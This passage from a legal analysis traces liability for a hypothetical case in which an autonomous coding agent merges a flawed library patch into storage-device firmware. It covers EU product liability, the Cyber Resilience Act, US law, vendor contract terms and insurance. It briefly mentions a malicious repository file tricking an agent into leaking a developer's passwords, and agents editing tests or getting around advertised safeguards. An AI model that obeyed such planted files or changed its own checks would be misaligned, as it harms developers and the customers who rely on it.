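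However, the owner has to show that the product itself broke the rules. Proof that the device had no protection against hostile archives helps much more than proof that nobody read the patch or that the company skipped its due diligence, which is only weak evidence about the device.

The same presumption applies if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. This would help an owner whose device wiped itself, but it is less useful when an attacker was involved.

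If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove after disclosure, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Once the owner has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if this kind of defect typically causes such damage. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on how courts should apply them.

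### The company's defences

Careful work is no defence under the directive. If two people had read the patch and missed the problem, the company would be just as liable to the owners as it is after an unattended merge, although it would have a stronger case with an authority considering a fine.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails in our example because the new model shipped with the flawed firmware. It would also fail if the company had sent the firmware to older devices as an update, because Article 11(2) removes the defence for defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it integrates an update, authorises someone else to do so, or can supply updates. The company set up the agent that merged the library,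 so it can't claim that the update was outside its control just because no employee knew about it.

The state-of-the-art defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the company knew. The attack on day 60 was of a well-known kind, so the defence fails here. The defence may get weaker as AI agents become better at finding obscure flaws, since it is hard to call a defect undiscoverable if an available tool could have found it. Member states can also restrict or remove the defence under certain conditions.

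The company can't reduce its liability by blaming the attackers, but it can ask for a reduction if the owner was also at fault, for instance by ignoring the firmware update for months and then opening a suspicious archive. Terms of sale that exclude liability have no effect on these claims.

An owner has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. For someone who learned all this from the company's warning on 30 April 2028, the period would end around 30 April 2031. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the device went on the market.

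### Whether source code is a product

Under Recital 13 of the directive, information is not a product. The recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software", so it could affect companies that supply code rather than finished programs.

The European Commission quoted this in a footnote to its March 2026 draft guidance on the CRA and concluded, very broadly, that "computer code itself does not constitute a product". It reasoned that a manufacturer that places such code on the market therefore can't be liable under the directive, though it may be liable under national tort law.

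That conclusion goes too far. The footnote belongs to a sentence about both source code and machine code, the form that a processor runs. All software is one or the other, so the conclusion would exclude almost all software from the rule that software is a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), recital 13 itself provides that a software developer should be treated as a manufacturer.

It makes more sense to read "mere source code" as code supplied as information, such as a textbook listing, and not as code supplied for customers to run. Programs in languages such as Python often run directly from their source code, and it would be strange if the choice of programming language decided whether an injured person could claim compensation. The draft guidance also states that it doesn't apply to other EU laws, so a court would have little reason to follow the footnote.

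The footnote may not have been kept in the final guidance of July 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) both summarise that guidance on source code under the CRA, and neither mentions product liability. Anyone relying on the footnote should first check that it is in the final document, C(2026) 5252.

Whether source code counts as a product makes no difference to the device owners, because they bought a device with working firmware. It would matter if a commercial firm had sold the library to the storage company as source code. That firm could argue that it had supplied only information, and that the storage company made it a product by compiling it. A court would then have to decide whether the compiled code was still the firm's component. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, which favours the owners.

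### How far member states have got

EU countries must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists only three that have done so: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland.

Germany appears to have made progress since then. Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new law would cover apps, other software and lost data from 9 December. Austria is further behind. Consultation on its draft law closed on 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

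If a country misses the deadline, an owner can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the owner may have a claim against the state for the delay. Such delays should rarely matter by 2028, but an owner should still check national law on matters such as compensation for distress.

Claims outside the directive depend on national contract and fault rules, which the directive does not change. The EU has no separate AI liability law to help with these claims. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive a proposal for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

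### Claims in the United States

In the United States, the owner of a device would mostly rely on state law, and the outcome would vary between states. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the owner to prove that the company didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The merge rule therefore matters much more than it does under the EU directive. Merging an update without reading it or testing it on malicious archives would be good evidence of carelessness if the product opens archives from strangers. Most states also have strict liability for defective products, but how far this covers software is unsettled.

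Even a careless company may not have to pay, because under the economic-loss rule a buyer who suffers only financial loss from a defective product generally has to rely on the contract and can't sue for negligence. The most important exception is for damage to property other than the product itself. An owner would argue that the lost files are such property, but courts disagree on whether data count.

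The contract may not provide much compensation either, because software terms often limit it to the purchase price and exclude claims for lost data. Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but they are less willing to do so for a business than for a consumer.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI did so autonomously. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The storage company therefore couldn't avoid a claim by saying that its agent had merged the update on its own.

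AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable for what an agent does. The owner still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and overcome the limits that the economic-loss rule and the contract place on recovery. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The developer could argue, for example, that the foundation should have tested the patch before merging it. Since the legislature could amend the section before 2028, a claimant should check the current wording.

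### Family photographs and trading data

Suppose the attackers wipe two of the storage company's devices. One belongs to a woman who kept 12 years of family photographs on it. She pays a specialist €600, and the specialist recovers half of the photographs. The other belongs to a small trading company, which loses its order records and €40,000 in profit as a result.

| | Family photographs | Trading data |
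|---|---|---|
| **Can the loss affect the fine under the CRA?** | Yes, as a consequence of the breach | Yes, as a consequence of the breach |
| **Product Liability Directive** | €600 for the recovery, plus distress if national law allows it | Nothing |
| **Price of the device** | Not under the directive, but perhaps from the seller under consumer law | Not under the directive, but perhaps from the seller under the contract |
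| **Other claims in the EU** | National law, usually with proof of fault | Contract, or national law with proof of fault |
| **United States** | Negligence, if the court treats the photographs as property and the terms allow it | Mainly the contract, which may exclude lost profit |

The trading company's claim under the directive fails for two separate reasons: the company isn't a natural person, and the data were for professional use. If its owner ran the business as a sole trader, she would be a natural person, but she would still get nothing for the data.

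The results differ because the directive protects people in their private lives. A consumer can't negotiate the terms on which she buys a storage device and is unlikely to have insurance for her photographs, while a business can at least try to negotiate and to insure its data. This distinction is reasonable for a large company, but much less convincing for a sole trader who bought the same device on the same terms and had no more chance to negotiate than the consumer did.

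Few consumers will go to court over €600. The directive lets someone act on behalf of several injured people if national law provides for it. Article 65 of the CRA also lets consumer organisations bring representative actions over breaches that harm consumers' collective interests. If 2,000 owners had each spent €600 on recovering files, the storage company would face a claim for €1.2 million, before any compensation for distress.

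## Recovering the loss from the agent's supplier or the contributor

If the storage company pays its customers €1.2 million, it could try to recover some of the money from the suppliers of the two coding agents, the foundation, and the developer whose agent wrote the patch. Under the terms that suppliers offered in 2026, it would probably recover very little from any of them, and would have a better chance with its insurer.

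### What the suppliers' contracts cover

The company has a contract only with the supplier of the agent that merged the library update. The developer's agent wrote the flaw, and the company never dealt with that agent's supplier. This is already a problem for the company, because an agent that merges an update after the tests pass is following its customer's instructions.

Three kinds of clause matter here. A warranty promises a level of quality, a liability cap limits what a party must pay, and an indemnity promises to cover the cost of a third party's claim. The table compares these clauses in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to Claude's business customers, with those in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and GitHub's general terms of April 2026.

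| | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check the output | The customer, who also decides where human review is appropriate | The customer | The user, who must review, test and validate it |
| Warranty | None for output | The service will match its documentation | None, and no guarantee that output is free of vulnerabilities |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; no lost profits or data | Amount paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct; no indirect loss | No lost profits or data, and no indirect loss |
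| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None under these terms |
| Claims the customer covers | Those about its inputs or forbidden uses | Those about its applications or content, or use that breaks the agreement | Those arising from its use of the service, including output in its products |

None of these suppliers promises to pay for a security flaw. OpenAI's newer agreement, effective 1 January 2026, has the same 12-month cap and intellectual-property indemnity, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. GitHub's business customers usually have a separate agreement. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, new generative AI terms have replaced the Copilot terms for licences bought directly since 5 March 2026. Under the older terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code*, customers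 "retain all responsibility" for their code, including Copilot's suggestions.

Suppliers' announcements can sound more generous than this. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended the company's indemnity to pre-release tools and their output, without the usual liability cap. The announcement extends an existing protection to more tools, so a customer has to check the main agreement to see which third-party claims it covers, and whether they include claims by device owners. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Announces Copilot Copyright Commitment to Address IP Infringement Concerns* (2023), the commitment that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, made for Copilot in 2023 covers copyright, patents, trademarks and trade secrets.

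Even the protection for intellectual property has gaps. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude output from the indemnity if the customer modified it or used it in combination with other companies' products. Read literally, this excludes almost every patch, because a patch is only useful when combined with existing code. Anthropic's narrower exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

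An indemnity can also cost the storage company money. If device owners sued OpenAI over code its agent wrote for the company, OpenAI could ask the company to cover the claim, because the customer's indemnity covers the customer's content, including output.

The company's best contractual argument would be that the agent didn't work as documented. If OpenAI's documentation said that the agent never merges a change after a failed security scan, and the agent merged one anyway, that would arguably breach the warranty. But if the company paid €24,000 a year for the service, the cap would limit its recovery to €24,000 unless it could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI would also argue that compensation paid to device owners is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes entirely.

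Courts generally enforce such limits between businesses, although national law may prevent a supplier from excluding liability for things like fraud. An EU customer of Anthropic would have to bring its claim under Irish law, before an arbitrator in Dublin.

### Whether an installed agent is a product under the CRA

A coding agent sold in the EU for installation on a developer's machine is software, and therefore a "product with digital elements" under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). If the agent can't write code without its supplier's hosted model, the CRA's rule on remote data processing, reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu, probably makes the model service part of the product too. This is less clear if the supplier rents the model from another company, because the supplier didn't develop it.

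The supplier is then the manufacturer of the agent and must make the *agent* secure. It should, for example, prevent a malicious file in a repository from tricking the agent into sending the developer's passwords to an attacker. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities in the agent.

Annex I mainly concerns protecting the product itself, its data and its users from attack, though one could argue that this duty also covers secure output. A coding agent exists to write code that people will run, and one that regularly leaves out safety checks does seem unfit for that purpose. But the missing file-name check never put the developer's computer in danger, and a compiler isn't insecure just because it turns flawed source code into a flawed program.

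Winning this argument wouldn't get the storage company its money back. An authority could fine the supplier or order it to improve the agent, but the CRA gives a manufacturer no right to recover its losses from another manufacturer.

### Recourse under the Product Liability Directive

Recourse is the right of someone who has paid for a loss to recover some or all of it from others liable for the same loss. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from any liable business, and the business that pays can then pursue the others under national law. The storage company therefore has to show that a supplier was also liable to the device owners.

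The most obvious way to recover the loss from the supplier is to treat it as a component manufacturer. A patch might qualify as a component, since components can be intangible, but the agent doesn't, because nobody built it into the device. However, whoever directs the agent has a better claim than the supplier to be the patch's manufacturer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in the output to the customer. The answer would be different if the device contained the supplier's software, for example to search an owner's photographs, and that software caused the damage.

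The company could argue instead that the agent itself was a defective product. According to DataGuidance's summary, Recital 13 covers developers of AI systems as well as other software, but the company would still have to prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One bad patch is weak evidence of that when the supplier tells customers to review the output. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent had left out the same check in hundreds of projects.

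Recourse is more useful against the seller of a commercial component. Suppose the storage company had bought the library from a software firm with 200 employees. If the storage company paid the owners €1.2 million and a national court held the software firm responsible for 40% of the loss, the storage company would recover €480,000.

The directive protects small software makers in one situation. A manufacturer has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if both of these are true:

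- the maker was a micro or small enterprise, counted together with its partner and linked companies, when it put the component on the market;
- the manufacturer had agreed in the contract to waive recourse.

A small firm without such a waiver can still face a recourse claim. A larger supplier has to rely on national contract law for any waiver or cap. The directive's ban on such limits protects only the injured person, not the storage company. Anthropic's cap expressly covers strict product liability and would probably also limit what a business customer could recover through recourse.

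### What EU AI law adds

The EU's AI Act doesn't give the storage company a right to compensation either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the act, but that most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain regulated products, their safety components, and systems for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Ordinary software development isn't one of those areas. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

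Providers of general-purpose models, which most coding agents use, have separate duties to document their models and give information to companies that build them into their own AI systems. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The storage company only uses a finished agent, so it may receive none of this documentation. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that agents worsen the existing gaps in information between companies that make models, those that build systems with them and those that use the systems. The storage company could therefore set a merge rule without knowing how often the agent's patches contain flaws.

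The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have given the storage company limited help with proof. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Businesses as well as consumers could have relied on it. But a coding agent usually isn't high-risk, and for other systems the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The storage company would also have had to show that the supplier was at fault.

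### Why a volunteer is unlikely to pay

The storage company accepted the library under an open-source licence, and these licences almost always exclude warranties and liability. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides the software "as is" and excludes claims against its authors and copyright holders. The Apache licence similarly protects contributors, except where the law requires otherwise, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

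The exclusion normally covers the outside developer's patch too. Under GitHub's terms, anyone who adds code to a repository with a licence notice provides that code under the same licence unless a separate agreement replaces that licence. The terms also make users responsible for harm from what they post, and the owner of a machine account responsible for what the machine does. These commitments help identify who was behind an agent, but users make them to GitHub, so the storage company probably can't enforce them.

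Without a contract, the company would have to sue the developer for negligence. The developer was careless in telling an agent to submit whatever passed the tests and not reading the result, but didn't control whether the foundation merged the patch or the company shipped it. Many courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for another's purely financial loss when the two have no contract. If a court did find the developer liable, it could reduce the award because the company hadn't tested its own product.

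Device owners might sue the developer directly. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves room for claims under national fault law, and the owners never agreed to the library's licence. But they would have to prove fault and causation, and they have an easier claim against the company.

Even a successful claim would probably recover little, because few volunteers have €1.2 million or insurance for this kind of loss. Manita and Amari point out that an agent cannot remedy harm that its contribution causes downstream, so the claim would always be against a person. Suing that person would also discourage others from contributing to libraries that the company gets for free.

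The licence also protects the foundation, and the Product Liability Directive exempts it. The company would have a better claim if it had paid the foundation for support or hired the developer to write the patch, because it could then rely on the promises in that contract.

### Whether suppliers should carry more of the loss

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. The Biden administration applied a similar idea to software in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, where it proposed shifting liability away from users and the open-source developers of components, and onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. Congress didn't enact the proposal, and it addressed software vendors generally, but the reasoning suits the suppliers of coding agents well.

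A supplier can improve every customer's code at once. If a supplier cut the flaw rate in the earlier estimate from 3% to 2%, the company would merge 5 flawed patches a year without review instead of 7.5. Across 1,000 such companies, that is 2,500 fewer a year. Suppliers also seem to have room for improvement, because Sun and colleagues found that agents often recognise flaws in their own code when asked about bugs. A supplier could make its agent ask itself about bugs before every submission.

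Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many parties develop and deploy an agent, and that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve this. Their argument also supports stronger rules for suppliers, though not necessarily an obligation to pay for every bad patch.

The suppliers take the opposite position in their contracts. OpenAI tells users of its personal agents and "related agentic features" that they decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give them. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI benefits from this allocation of responsibility, but people who don't sell agents also agree with much of it. The Linux kernel's maintainers, for example, make the person who submits AI-generated code fully responsible for it.

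Only the customer knows whether the unpacking code will run in a private experiment or in a device full of family photographs. If suppliers were fully liable, customers would have less reason to test, and suppliers would raise their prices or turn away risky customers. Companies could also move to free models they run themselves, in which case there may be no supplier worth suing.

The storage company's case mostly supports the suppliers. Its agent wrote none of the flawed code, and a single hostile archive in the company's tests would have stopped the update. The argument for supplier liability is much stronger when the supplier knows that its agent is making the same mistake for thousands of customers, or when the agent gets around a safeguard that the supplier advertised. The supplier then has information that customers couldn't get by testing their own products, and a 12-month cap gives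 the supplier too little reason to act on it.

### Where the money would come from

Suppose the storage company has liability insurance that covers this loss. The company must pay the first €50,000 itself (the excess), and the insurer pays up to €1 million above that. These figures are invented, like the €24,000 fee.

| Source | Likely recovery | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the company's agent | Nothing; at most €24,000 | The agent followed the company's merge rule |
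| Supplier of the developer's agent | Nothing | No contract, and a defect would be hard to prove |
| Foundation | Nothing | Licence, and non-commercial supply |
| Outside developer | Nothing | Licence, weak causation and little money |
| Insurer | €1 million | Exclusions in the policy |

The company would bear €200,000 of the €1.2 million, or €176,000 if its supplier paid the full €24,000. It would also bear its repair costs and any fine, since many countries restrict insurance for regulatory fines.

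The company's insurance may not cover this kind of event. General liability policies often exclude lost data, and some insurers now exclude claims involving generative AI. The company should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers customers' data, code written by AI, and updates that nobody reviewed. It must also describe its merge rule accurately when applying for the policy. If it says that a developer reviews every update, the insurer may refuse to pay after finding in the logs that some were merged without review.

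A small customer will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but a large one may be able to negotiate. The most useful changes would be:

- a higher cap for security failures, such as €1 million instead of 12 months' fees;
- a clause that treats compensation paid to the company's customers as a direct loss;
- warranties about specific behaviour, for example that the agent won't edit tests or merge after a failed scan;
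- prompt notice when the supplier learns that a model repeatedly makes a particular security mistake;
- access to session logs and model versions for as long as the company may face claims;
- a limit on the company's duty to indemnify the supplier for claims about output.

The warranties and the notice may be easier to obtain than the higher cap. A claim of €1.2 million equals 50 years of this customer's fees, so a supplier that accepted that risk would charge for it. Giving notice of a repeated mistake would cost the supplier far less and could let the company fix its product before anyone loses files.

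The company should also save a copy of the terms each time they change. Anthropic can update its standard terms with 30 days' notice, but the changes don't apply retroactively, so a dispute about a merge in March 2028 could depend on a version that is no longer online.
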